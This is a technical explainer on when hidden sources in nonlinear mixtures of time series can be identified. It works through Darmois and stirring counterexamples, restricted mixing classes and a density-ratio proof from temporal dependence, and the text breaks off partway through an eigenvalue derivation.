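# Identifiability of hidden sources in nonlinear mixtures of time series

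## What does it mean to recover hidden sources from observed signals?

Blind source separation is the problem of recovering hidden signals from recordings that mix them, without knowing how they were mixed. In the standard example, two people speak at once, each of a listener's ears receives a blend of both voices, and the listener wants to separate them. Independent component analysis (ICA) approaches this problem by assuming that the hidden signals are statistically independent. Nonlinear ICA extends ICA to mixtures more complicated than weighted sums.

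Such mixtures are common in engineering. Schell and Oberhauser (2021), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals*, describe a wind turbine whose cracked gears and other faults cause vibrations. The gearbox transmits and mixes these vibrations, generally nonlinearly, and sensors on its casing record the result. Machine learning has a similar problem. A neural network turns images or text into internal features, and a researcher who wants to interpret those features has to know whether they correspond to anything in the process that generated the data. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe identifiability, the property that makes such a correspondence possible, as a recognised prerequisite for reliable interpretation.

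In a nonlinear mixture, independence at a single moment is not enough to identify the sources, but their dependence on their own past can make them identifiable. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) showed that if this dependence is strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian, the sources can be recovered, in a precise and somewhat limited sense, from almost any smooth mixture.

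### The mixing model

Take a toy gearbox with two vibrating parts and two sensors. Write s₁(t) and s₂(t) for the vibrations of the two parts at time t, and suppose the sensors record

x₁(t) = s₁(t) + ½ sin s₂(t)

x₂(t) = s₂(t) + ½ sin s₁(t)

Each hidden series sᵢ(t) is a source. The mixing function f turns the pair of sources into the pair of readings, and the general model is x(t) = f(s(t)).

An engineer who knew f could recover the sources from the readings by refining a guess. The first guesses for s₁ and s₂ are the readings x₁ and x₂ themselves. Each new guess for s₁ is x₁ minus half the sine of the previous guess for s₂, and each new guess for s₂ is x₂ minus half the sine of the previous guess for s₁. Each round at least halves the error, so the guesses converge on the one pair of source values that produced the reading. This f is invertible, meaning that no two pairs of source values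 produce the same reading. It is also smooth, meaning that f and its inverse have as many continuous derivatives as the proofs require (two, in Schell and Oberhauser's theorems). In the blind problem, the engineer has the same readings but doesn't know f.

The basic model also assumes that there are as many sensors as sources, that the sensors add no noise, and that f stays the same throughout the recording. Each reading depends only on the sources at that instant, so the model excludes echoes and delays.

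When the sources are time series, independence means that any collection of values of s₁, at whatever times, is independent of any collection of values of s₂. This does not restrict how s₁(t) relates to s₁(t−1), so a source can depend heavily on its own past and still be independent of every other source.

### Identifiability

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observed data. In its example of a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads, the long-run share of heads determines that parameter. If a computer program instead draws a number z from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever z is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the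 ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 5 both give heads about 84% of the time, so no number of runs can distinguish them.

Identifiability is a property of the model, and theorists assess it as if the data were unlimited. An algorithm can still fail on an identifiable model because the recording is too short or the optimisation stalls at a poor solution. It can also fit the data perfectly yet return sources that bear little relation to the true ones if the model is unidentifiable.

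In a mixing model, the unknowns are the function f and the distribution of the sources, and requiring the data to determine both exactly would be too strict. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, use a relaxed definition of identifiability, under which any two models in the class that generate the same distribution of observations must be equivalent, meaning that they differ only in specified, harmless ways. The guarantee also requires the true process to belong to the class, so a theorem about two vibrating parts and two sensors does not apply if the real gearbox has three vibrating parts.

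### What the data leave open

Two ambiguities are unavoidable. The order of the sources is one, since nothing in the readings marks one gear as the first.

The other is the scale on which each source is measured. In the toy gearbox, define r₁ = exp(s₁) and rewrite the sensors as x₁ = log r₁ + ½ sin s₂ and x₂ = s₂ + ½ sin(log r₁). The readings are unchanged, r₁ is still independent of s₂, and the new mixing function is still smooth and invertible on the values that r₁ takes, so we can't tell from any recording whether the source was s₁ or its exponential. Any smooth invertible function of a single source can be substituted in the same way, as long as the model leaves the distribution of each source unspecified.

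The best general outcome is therefore coordinate-wise recovery, in which each estimated source is an invertible function of exactly one true source and the order of the sources is unknown. A continuous invertible function of one variable either always rises or always falls, so the estimate still preserves or reverses the ranking of a source's values. The engineer can tell when the vibration of one gear reached an extreme, but not whether it was a high or a low, or what its value was in the original units. The shape of the source's histogram is also lost, because a suitable rescaling can turn it into almost any other shape.

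Identifiability theorems differ in how much they deliver, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to interpret a single coordinate.

| Grade of recovery | Example of estimated sources | What one estimated coordinate contains |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order and scale | −3s₂, 2s₁ | one source, in unknown units |
| Coordinate-wise | s₂ + s₂³, exp(s₁) | one source, on an unknown monotone scale |
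| Up to a linear map | s₁ + s₂, s₁ − 2s₂ | a weighted sum of the sources |
| Block-wise | g₁(s₁, s₂), g₂(s₁, s₂), g₃(s₃) | an unknown function of the sources in one block |

These grades cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Recovery up to a linear map preserves straight lines and proportions but may mix every source into every coordinate, whereas coordinate-wise recovery keeps the sources separate but distorts each one.

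Linear recovery is often an intermediate step, after which ordinary linear ICA can try to finish the separation. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) takes this approach for sources whose statistics change over time. Its method first recovers a linear mixture of functions of the individual sources, then uses linear ICA to separate those functions. In some cases the functions are squares or absolute values, so the sign of each source is lost and the sources are not fully recovered coordinate by coordinate. Block-wise recovery may be enough for some applications, for instance if one block holds everything about an object's position and another holds everything about the lighting. However, it does not justify interpreting any single coordinate within a block.

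### The linear benchmark

If the mixing is linear, so that x = As for an unknown invertible matrix A, independence can be enough to recover the sources. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gave this problem its classical form. By Comon's theorem, if the sources are independent and non-constant and at most one of them is Gaussian, then any invertible linear transformation of the data that yields independent coordinates recovers the sources up to order and scale, including sign. The theorem assumes nothing about how successive samples depend on one another, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) makes explicit, so shuffling the recording would not change the answer.

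A short calculation for two sources shows where the Gaussian condition comes from. First whiten the data, that is, transform them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Give the sources variance 1 as well, by convention. The only remaining uncertainty is then a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Suppose that the analyst has arrived at the sources rotated by an angle θ:

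y₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ

y₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Let q₁ and q₂ be the logarithms of the two source densities, and assume that both are smooth. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, their joint log-density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative vanishes. Working out that derivative gives

∂² log p(y₁, y₂) / ∂y₁∂y₂ = sin θ cos θ · [q₁″(s₁) − q₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

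If sin θ cos θ = 0, then θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and the analyst has the true sources, perhaps swapped or with their signs reversed. Otherwise q₁″(s₁) must equal q₂″(s₂) at every pair of values. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must be the same constant, and only a Gaussian density has a logarithm with a constant second derivative. One non-Gaussian source therefore rules out this second case. Hyvärinen and colleagues extend the argument to any number of sources by comparing eigenvalue decompositions. Comon built on the older Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which does not require smooth densities.

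Independence alone is not enough to recover two Gaussian sources from their mixtures. Two independent standard Gaussian variables have the joint density (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating them by 45 degrees, to (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2, gives two variables that are also independent standard Gaussians. The same is true for every other angle, so the original axes cannot be determined from the data. By contrast, the joint values of two independent sources that are uniform on the same interval, centered at zero, fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation stands the square on its corner. When one rotated coordinate is near its maximum, the other must be near zero, so the two are dependent and the rotation can be detected.

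### Time series terms

A time series contains information that a shuffled sample lacks. A series is stationary if its statistics do not change over time: the joint distribution of s(t) and s(t−1), for example, is the same at every t, and likewise for longer stretches. Its autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between s(t) and s(t−k). The simplest stationary series with memory is the first-order autoregressive process,

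s(t) = ρ s(t−1) + ε(t), with |ρ| < 1,

where ε(t), the innovation, is a fresh random input, independent of the past and drawn from the same distribution at each step. If the innovation has finite variance, the autocorrelation at lag k is ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.9 it is still about 0.35 after ten steps.

Autocorrelation alone helps with linear mixtures, and Hyvärinen and colleagues list it as an alternative to non-Gaussianity. Suppose the two Gaussian sources above are autoregressive processes with coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂. After a rotation by θ, the covariance between y₁(t) and y₂(t−1) is sin θ cos θ · (ρ₁ − ρ₂). If the coefficients differ, any rotation that mixes the sources leaves a detectable correlation across time. If they are equal, this covariance is zero for every θ and can't reveal the mixing.

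A time series can have temporal dependence even when its autocorrelation is zero. This happens, for example, when large movements tend to follow large movements but their direction is random.

The word "Gaussian" also has two senses that are easy to confuse. A series has a Gaussian marginal distribution if its values at any one time follow a bell curve. It is a Gaussian process if its values at every finite set of times are jointly Gaussian, which is a much stronger condition. For example, an autoregressive process with Gaussian innovations, started from its stationary distribution, is a Gaussian process. Its exponential has a heavily skewed histogram but is only the same series on a different scale. Conversely, an autoregressive process whose innovations have a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, can be rescaled until its histogram is an exact bell curve. The rescaled series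 has a Gaussian marginal distribution but is not a Gaussian process, because the distribution of the next value given the previous one still has a sharp peak, which no smooth rescaling can remove. Since nonlinear mixing leaves the scale of each source undetermined, we can't tell from a histogram whether a source is a rescaled Gaussian process, and need the joint distribution of its values at different times.

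### Scoring a recovery

In simulations, researchers can compare the estimated sources with the true ones. They usually score the estimates with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compute the absolute correlation between every true source and every estimated one, then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total correlation. The MCC is the average over the matched pairs and ranges from 0 to 1.

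Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is lowered by a curved rescaling, so some studies use rank correlation, which is unaffected by any monotone change of scale. For recovery up to a linear map, *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) instead reports R², the share of the variance in the true sources that a linear function of the estimates explains. In the example of the 45-degree rotation, each rotated coordinate has a correlation of about 0.71 with each source, so the MCC is 0.71, but R² is 1 because a linear map recovers both sources exactly. Even a high MCC can be misleading, for example when the true sources are strongly correlated with one another, as Joshi and colleagues found.

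## Why is independence at a single moment not enough?

Independence is enough to identify the sources in a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian, but it is not enough in a nonlinear mixture. Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, there are always infinitely many ways to transform the data into independent components. Many of these components are still mixtures of the sources, rather than reordered or rescaled versions of them.

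The result applies when each reading is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the order of the readings carries no information. The analyst then knows only the joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ at a single moment.

### The Darmois construction

The simplest false solution goes back to 1952, when, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount in their review, Darmois showed how to build a variable that is independent of any given x₁. Keep x₁ as it is and define

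y = F(x₂ | x₁), the probability that the second reading is at most x₂, given that the first is x₁.

This y is a rank, the fraction of readings with the same x₁ whose second reading is no larger than this one. If the conditional distribution of the second reading given x₁ is continuous, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so y and x₁ are independent.

For a fixed x₁, the rank y rises with x₂, so x₁ and y together determine x₂. An invertible function therefore maps the pair (x₁, y) to the sensor readings, and a model with x₁ and y as its sources fits the data perfectly. In the toy gearbox, the first sensor's raw output, s₁ + ½ sin s₂, could be mistaken for a source. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this "the absurd case", because any observed variable would qualify as an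 independent component.

Two waiting times make a convenient example. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1, and let the sensors record x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. The joint density of the sources is exp(−(s₁ + s₂)), which is constant wherever the total is constant. Given a total of x₁, the second wait is therefore uniform between 0 and x₁, and its rank is

y = x₂ / x₁ = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂).

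The Darmois components are the total wait and the second source's share of it. For instance, waits of 1 and 3 become a total of 4 and a share of 0.75. The total and the share are independent, yet each depends on both sources. This mixture is linear and its sources are non-Gaussian, so linear ICA would recover s₁ and s₂. The ambiguity arises only when the analyst also allows nonlinear mixtures.

With more sensors the construction proceeds one variable at a time:

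y₁ = F(x₁), y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁), y₃ = F(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, compare this construction to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular by removing from each new vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. A change of variables confirms that the construction works. Since yᵢ depends only on x₁ to xᵢ, the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) is triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These entries are p(x₁), p(x₂ | x₁), p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, so their product is p(x), the density of the data. The density of y is p(x) divided by this determinant, so it equals 1 everywhere in the unit cube, and the components are therefore uniform and independent.

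Reordering the sensors or first applying a linear transformation to the data gives a different solution. Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction produces independent components even when the true sources depend on one another. An analyst who fits an unrestricted nonlinear model and finds independent components has therefore learned nothing about whether independent sources exist.

### Scrambling the sources without changing their distribution

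Ruling out Darmois solutions for their lopsided form, in which one component depends on a single sensor, would not remove every false solution, because others treat the sources evenly.

Start with two independent standard normal sources, z₁ and z₂. Rotating them by a fixed angle, as in the linear case, gives two more independent standard normals. Now let the angle depend on the distance from the origin, r = √(z₁² + z₂²):

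u₁ = z₁ cos α(r) − z₂ sin α(r)

u₂ = z₁ sin α(r) + z₂ cos α(r)

Every circle around the origin turns rigidly, but circles of different sizes turn by different amounts, as in a stirred cup of coffee. In polar coordinates, the map sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + α(r)). It leaves r unchanged, and since the shift in φ depends only on r, it also preserves area. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on r, so the density of the new pair is

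p(u₁, u₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2),

and u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard normals. Turning each circle back by α(r) undoes the map, so it is invertible.

One choice that is smooth everywhere is α(r) = (π/4)r². With z₂ held at zero, the angle is 45 degrees when z₁ is 1, and the scrambled pair is (0.71, 0.71). The pair becomes (0, 1.41) when z₁ reaches 1.41 and (−2, 0) when z₁ reaches 2. The estimate traces a spiral as z₁ increases, so neither u₁ nor u₂ is a rescaled version of either source.

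Linear mixtures of Gaussians leave one angle undetermined, whereas here a whole function α is undetermined. α could be zero beyond some radius, in which case the false solution would match the true sources outside that radius and scramble them only inside it. Checking the estimates against known source values in one region therefore would not show whether they are correct elsewhere.

The same trick works for other continuous distributions. Suppose that each source has a smooth density that is positive on an interval, and write F₁ and F₂ for the cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a value no larger than s. Let Φ be the same function for a standard normal. The procedure has three steps:

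1. Replace each source by zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(sᵢ)), which is standard normal.
2. Rotate (z₁, z₂) to (u₁, u₂), by a fixed angle or by one that varies with r.
3. Return to the original scale with sᵢ′ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(uᵢ)).

The new pair has the same joint distribution as the old one. With a fixed rotation of 45 degrees, for example, waiting times of 1.84 and 0.69 both become 1.43. Gresele and colleagues describe the version with a fixed rotation, and Locatello and colleagues used a variant of the Darmois argument in their impossibility theorem for disentangled representations.

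The counterexample is more direct with uniform sources. Their joint values fill a square, and a nonlinear map can stir a disc inside the square without moving anything outside it. Because the joint density is constant on the disc and the stirring preserves area, the square stays evenly filled and the outputs are still independent. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) also gives a counterexample with non-Gaussian sources that all have the same density, which is flat in the middle and has Gaussian-shaped tails.

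All these maps are measure-preserving, meaning that they leave the distribution of the sources unchanged. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, explain why the sources cannot be recovered if such a map m mixes the coordinates. Since m(s) has the same distribution as s, applying the mixing function f to either gives the same distribution of observations. Conversely, if an analyst finds independent components and rescales each one to match the distribution of a true source, the map from the true sources to these components is measure-preserving. For a uniform distribution on an interval, the only smooth invertible measure-preserving maps are the identity and the reflection, but in two or more dimensions there are infinitely many.

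### Polar coordinates

The Box–Muller transform, a standard recipe for generating random normal numbers, is a familiar case of the same ambiguity. It starts with two independent variables U₁ and U₂, both uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

R = √(−2 ln U₁), θ = 2πU₂, x₁ = R cos θ, x₂ = R sin θ.

The probability that R exceeds r is the probability that U₁ is below exp(−r²/2), which is exp(−r²/2). If a point's coordinates are two independent standard normals, its distance from the origin has this same distribution, and its direction is uniform and independent of the distance. So x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals. An analyst who receives them would find them already independent and report them as the sources, although the process that generated them used a radius and an angle.

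Wind measurements could pose the same problem. If the eastward and northward components of the wind are independent normals with mean zero and equal variance, its speed and direction are independent too. The distribution of the readings cannot settle which pair is the real one. (Strictly, the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero, so the map is invertible only after removing one half-line from the plane. The readings fall on that line with probability zero.)

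### Why non-Gaussian sources no longer help

A linear model can only stretch, flip or shift a single source, so a non-Gaussian source stays non-Gaussian. A nonlinear model can also change the shape of the source's distribution. If a component y has cumulative distribution function F, then G⁻¹(F(y)) has distribution function G, for any continuous G. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) notes, G can be Gaussian, so non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the sources.

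Even exact knowledge of the source distributions would not be enough. Suppose an engineer knows that both hidden waiting times are exponential with mean 1. The total and the share do not have this distribution, but rescaling each of them separately gives

a = s₁ + s₂ − ln(1 + s₁ + s₂)

b = ln(1 + s₂/s₁)

For example, waits of 1 and 3 become a = 2.39 and b = 1.39. The variables a and b are independent, and both are exponential with mean 1, so no test that uses only the distribution at a single moment can distinguish them from the true sources.

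In their textbook, Hyvärinen and colleagues attribute to Lin a count of unknowns that gives a rough idea of why the linear case is so different. Near any one point, a smooth mixture of two sources is approximately linear, with a 2 × 2 matrix that has two unknown entries once the scales are set aside. Independence gives one equation at that point, because the mixed second derivative of the sources' log-density must be zero. In a linear mixture the matrix is the same everywhere, so a second point can provide the missing equation unless both sources are Gaussian. In a nonlinear mixture the matrix changes from point to point, so each new point adds two unknowns along with its one equation.

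Many generative neural networks also have the linear problem. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out in their review that variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks often assume Gaussian latent variables, so even an ordinary rotation of those variables is undetectable.

### Restricting the mixing function

One solution is to allow fewer mixing functions. In a post-nonlinear mixture, the sources first mix linearly and each sensor then distorts its own reading. Taleb and Jutten showed that independence is usually enough to identify the sources of such a mixture up to order and scale, as in the linear case. The model suits imperfect sensors, but in their textbook Hyvärinen and colleagues call it a "somewhat arbitrary constraint" for other applications. It does not cover the toy gearbox, where the nonlinearity acts on the sources before they are added.

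Requiring the mixing to be conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, rules out the stirring map, which shears small squares. Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed that, for two sources and under further assumptions, this requirement makes the solution unique up to a rotation. Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for three or more sources, and for two sources with bounded ranges and densities bounded above and below. The remaining ambiguities are order, sign, shifts and a common scale. However, the model is narrow because, with three or more sources and equally many sensors, Liouville's theorem allows only a small family of conformal maps, described by finitely many parameters. More maps are possible when there are more sensors than sources.

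Other geometric restrictions achieve less. Buchholz and colleagues proved that volume-preserving mixing functions are not identifiable, which is consistent with stirring, since it preserves area. Gresele and colleagues proposed that small changes in different sources should move the observations in perpendicular directions. Buchholz and colleagues proved a local form of identifiability for this class, but the global question is still unresolved according to *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025). Polar coordinates satisfy the perpendicularity condition, so the Box–Muller example still applies unless the model also excludes Gaussian sources.

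Nguyen and Fu use a different property of the mixing function, the spread of its gradients. Each observed variable has a gradient, which lists how fast it changes with each source. At every value of the sources, these gradients must all lie in a diamond whose corners are on the source axes, and the smallest convex region around them must contain the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the diamond. A further condition restricts where the ellipsoid and this region touch. The learning method fits an invertible network to the data, caps the sum of the absolute entries in each gradient, and maximises the average of log det(JᵀJ), where J is the Jacobian of the learned mixing function.

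A linear example shows why this favours the true axes. Suppose four sensors record s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂, and the cap is 1. Every gradient meets the cap, and det(JᵀJ) is 4. If the analyst rotates the source axes by 45 degrees, the absolute entries of each gradient add up to 1.41. The analyst must then stretch the rotated coordinates to satisfy the cap, which lowers the determinant to 1.

The theorem does not require independent sources, auxiliary variables or a sparse Jacobian (meaning that each source affects only some of the observations). However, it requires at least twice as many observed variables as sources, so the gearbox would need at least four sensors. Each source must also dominate at least one observed variable that rises as the source rises and another that falls as it rises. Since these conditions concern the unknown mixing function, the analyst needs an outside reason to believe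 they hold. Nguyen and Fu tested the method on synthetic data and on gene activity in single cells.

A learning method can also restrict the mixing function implicitly. The 2001 textbook describes a simulation in which a random neural network turned eight sources into 20 noisy signals. Linear ICA recovered the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.7 decibels, so the errors were almost as large as the sources. A Bayesian method that fitted a network with 50 hidden units, without using the order of the samples, reached 17.3 decibels, or about 54 times as much signal power as error power. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because the true mixture came from a small network and the method favoured simple models of a similar type. For other mixtures, its success would depend on whether the simplest explanation is also the true one.

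### Observing something more

The mixing function can remain unrestricted if the analyst observes something besides x. An auxiliary variable, such as a class label, can help if it changes the distributions of the sources but leaves them independent given each of its values. The 2019 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires at least 2n + 1 values of this variable for n sources (five for two sources), and these values must affect the source distributions in sufficiently varied ways.

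A second recording of the same sources can also be enough. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) consider two recordings with different mixing functions, where noise disturbs each source separately before the second mixing. If the first recording has no noise, the sources can be recovered coordinate-wise. The proof requires the noise in the second, and this noise must depend on the source values in a sufficiently complex way. Adding Gaussian noise of fixed variance does not satisfy this condition.

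In a time series, the previous reading can replace a label or a second set of sensors. The true sources are independent of each other across different moments as well as at the same moment, while coordinates scrambled by a Darmois or stirring map are generally not independent across different moments. For this to help, each source must have a strong, non-Gaussian dependence on its own past. Schell and Oberhauser give the extreme case of failure, a source that stays constant in time, where observing it a second time adds no information.

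## How do two moments in time fix the coordinates?

Because the mixing function is the same at every moment, the analyst looks for one unmixing function to apply to every reading. If each source depends on its own past, each pair of consecutive values of the first resulting coordinate must be independent of the corresponding pair for the second, which is a stronger condition than independence at a single moment.

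### Stirring two sources that have memory

The stirring map from the previous section rotates each point by an angle of (π/4)r², where r is its distance from the origin. Here the two standard normal sources, z₁ and z₂, are now Gaussian autoregressive processes with the same coefficient ρ, close to 1, so both move slowly. At any single moment, the stirred coordinates, w₁ and w₂, are still independent standard normals.

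When the sources are at (1, 0), the stirred pair (w₁, w₂) is at (0.71, 0.71). Over the next time step, a small change δ in z₁ changes the stirred pair by about (−0.40δ, 1.82δ), and the same change in z₂ changes it by about (−0.71δ, 0.71δ). In both cases, w₁ and w₂ move in opposite directions. Because the random steps in z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal variance, the resulting steps in w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of about −0.78. If w₁ and w₂ were independent series, their next values would be uncorrelated given their present values, so an analyst with enough data can reject the stirred coordinates.

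These two sources have the same ρ, so a fixed rotation of them would still pass the test. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) proves that no rotation of two Gaussian sources can be detected if, after rescaling, the sources have the same conditional distribution given their values at all other times. In this example, memory rules out the stirring map but leaves the angle of rotation undetermined.

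The test is useful only if the unmixing function depends on the current reading alone. Suppose that the analyst could also use earlier readings, and applied the Darmois construction to each new reading given the past:

y₁(t) = F(x₁(t) | all earlier readings)

y₂(t) = F(x₂(t) | x₁(t), all earlier readings)

Whatever the data, these ranks are uniform and independent of one another, both within a moment and across moments, so they pass the wider test without revealing anything about the sources. Liu's learning algorithm has to avoid a related problem. In each round it computes a correction that depends on the surrounding time points, so the same value could be transformed differently at different times. To prevent this, the algorithm fits a single map to the corrections and applies that map at every time point.

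### The density ratio

Building on an earlier argument by Hyvarinen and Morioka, Schell and Oberhauser give a full proof that two moments in time are enough to fix the coordinates. They start by comparing the readings in their real order with the same readings shuffled.

Write x for the reading at time t and x′ for the reading one step earlier, and let s and s′ be the source values that produced them. By the usual change of variables, the density of a reading is the density of the sources times a volume factor D(x), the absolute determinant of the Jacobian of f⁻¹ at x:

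p(x) = p(s) D(x)

p(x, x′) = p(s, s′) D(x) D(x′)

Dividing the joint density by the two single-moment densities cancels both volume factors:

p(x, x′) / [p(x) p(x′)] = p(s, s′) / [p(s) p(s′)]

The sources are independent series, so the right-hand side is a product with one factor per source. Taking logarithms gives the density-ratio identity,

log p(x, x′) − log p(x) − log p(x′) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(sᵢ, sᵢ′),

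where Pᵢ(a, b) = log pᵢ(a, b) − log pᵢ(a) − log pᵢ(b) is the same quantity for source i alone.

The left-hand side measures how much more often two readings follow one another than they would if the recording were shuffled. A value of log 2 means twice as often. An analyst with unlimited data could compute the left-hand side without knowing anything about f. No such identity holds at a single moment, because log p(x) contains the unknown term log D(x). The analyst can then always choose a false unmixing function whose volume factor makes up the difference, a freedom they don't have with two moments.

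Now suppose that a second unmixing function also produces independent series. Let r be the map from the true sources to these estimated ones, and assume that it is smooth and invertible. The estimated sources have their own terms P̃ᵢ, and these must add up to the same left-hand side, since the readings have not changed. Writing u for the true source values at time t and v for those at time t−1,

Σᵢ P̃ᵢ(rᵢ(u), rᵢ(v)) = Σᵢ Pᵢ(uᵢ, vᵢ) for all u and v.

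The proof has to show that this equation forces each rᵢ to depend on only one source.

### Differentiating once at each time

Differentiate both sides with respect to uⱼ, the current value of source j, and then with respect to vₖ, the previous value of source k. On the right-hand side, each term involves only one source, so the result is zero unless j = k. When j = k, it is

ξⱼ(uⱼ, vⱼ) = ∂² log pⱼ(uⱼ, vⱼ) / ∂uⱼ∂vⱼ.

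The single-moment densities have dropped out because each depends on only one of the two values.

On the left, let qᵢ be the corresponding mixed derivative of P̃ᵢ, evaluated at rᵢ(u) and rᵢ(v). The chain rule gives

Σᵢ qᵢ · (∂rᵢ/∂uⱼ)(u) · (∂rᵢ/∂vₖ)(v).

The equation contains no second derivatives of r. The first differentiation produces a slope of r at u, which does not depend on v and so is a constant in the second differentiation. If both differentiations were at the same moment, the equation would also contain second derivatives of r.

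For two sources, setting j = 1 and k = 2 gives

q₁ (∂r₁/∂u₁)(u) (∂r₁/∂v₂)(v) + q₂ (∂r₂/∂u₁)(u) (∂r₂/∂v₂)(v) = 0.

This holds if r₁ depends only on the first source and r₂ only on the second. A mixture can satisfy it only if its two terms cancel for every combination of current and previous values.

Let J(u) be the Jacobian of r at u, with the slopes of rᵢ in row i. Put the qᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Q(u, v) and the ξᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Ξ(u, v), with zeros elsewhere. All the equations then fit into one, the Jacobian equation:

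J(u)ᵀ Q(u, v) J(v) = Ξ(u, v).

This condition rules out the stirring map for any nonzero ρ, whether the sources move slowly or quickly. For a standard normal autoregressive source, ξ is the constant ρ/(1 − ρ²), so Ξ is a multiple of the identity matrix when both sources have the same ρ. Setting v = u then requires J(u)J(u)ᵀ to be diagonal. The stirring map fails this requirement because the off-diagonal entry at (1, 0) is −π²/8, or about −1.23. A fixed rotation meets it because JJᵀ is the identity matrix.

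### Uniform dependence

The next steps divide by Ξ(u, v), which is possible only if none of its diagonal entries is zero. Hyvarinen and Morioka guarantee this with a condition on each source. They call a source uniformly dependent if the mixed derivative

ξ(a, b) = ∂² log p(a, b) / ∂a∂b

of the log-density of (s(t), s(t−1)) exists, is continuous and is nowhere zero.

Ordinary dependence is a weaker condition. If s(t) and s(t−1) are independent, then log p(a, b) is a function of a plus a function of b, so ξ is zero everywhere. For a smooth density that is positive everywhere, dependence implies only that ξ is nonzero somewhere.

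The Gaussian autoregressive source is uniformly dependent whenever ρ is not zero. Another example is an autoregressive source whose innovations have the density ½ sech²(ε), a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The log-density of s(t) given s(t−1) is then −2 log cosh(a − ρb) plus a constant, and differentiating gives

ξ(a, b) = 2ρ sech²(a − ρb).

This becomes small when the innovation is large, but it never reaches zero.

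Since ξ is continuous and never zero, it must have the same sign everywhere. This requirement excludes some ordinary sources that depend strongly on their past, including the earlier example in which large movements follow one another in random directions. In that example, flipping the sign of a leaves p(a, b) unchanged, so ξ changes sign with a and must be zero at a = 0. The source is therefore not uniformly dependent, even though its values at different times are dependent.

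Later theorems allow such isolated zeros. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the set where ξ is zero contains no open region. Schell and Oberhauser require ξ to be nonzero at almost every point where a = b, and on a dense set of other points. They add the first condition because their proof uses the Jacobian equation at (u, u), and ξ can be zero whenever a = b even if it is nonzero at almost every other point.

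A whole region of zeros can make recovery impossible. Suppose each of two sources has an interval of values in which its exact position is unrelated to the values before and after, though whether it enters the interval may depend on the past. The two intervals form a rectangle in the space of source values. If an analyst scrambled the points inside this rectangle while preserving their distribution at a single moment, the distribution of consecutive pairs would not change either, so no test based on those pairs could detect the error.

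### The eigenvalue argument

The Jacobian equation contains two unknown matrices, J(u) and J(v), in addition to the unknown Q. Two more versions of the equation make it possible to eliminate J(v). One has the value u at both times and the other has v at both times:

J(u)ᵀ Q(u, v) J(v) = Ξ(u, v)

J(u)ᵀ Q(u, u) J(u) = Ξ(u, u)

J(v)ᵀ Q(v, v) J(v) = Ξ(v, v)

The sources have probability zero of repeating their values exactly, but the equations concern densities, which are defined at such pairs too.

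Uniform dependence makes Ξ(u, v) invertible, so every matrix on the left of the first equation is invertible as well. Solving that equation for J(v) gives

J(v) = Q(u, v)⁻¹ J(u)⁻ᵀ Ξ(u, v),

where J(u)⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of J(u). Substitute this into the third equation and multiply on both sides by Ξ(u, v)⁻¹. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order, so the result simplifies to

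J(u)⁻¹ Q(v, v) Q(u, v)⁻² J(u)⁻ᵀ = Ξ(v, v) Ξ(u, v)⁻².

Now multiply each side on the right by the corresponding side of the second equation. The factors J(u)⁻ᵀ and J(u)ᵀ cancel, leaving

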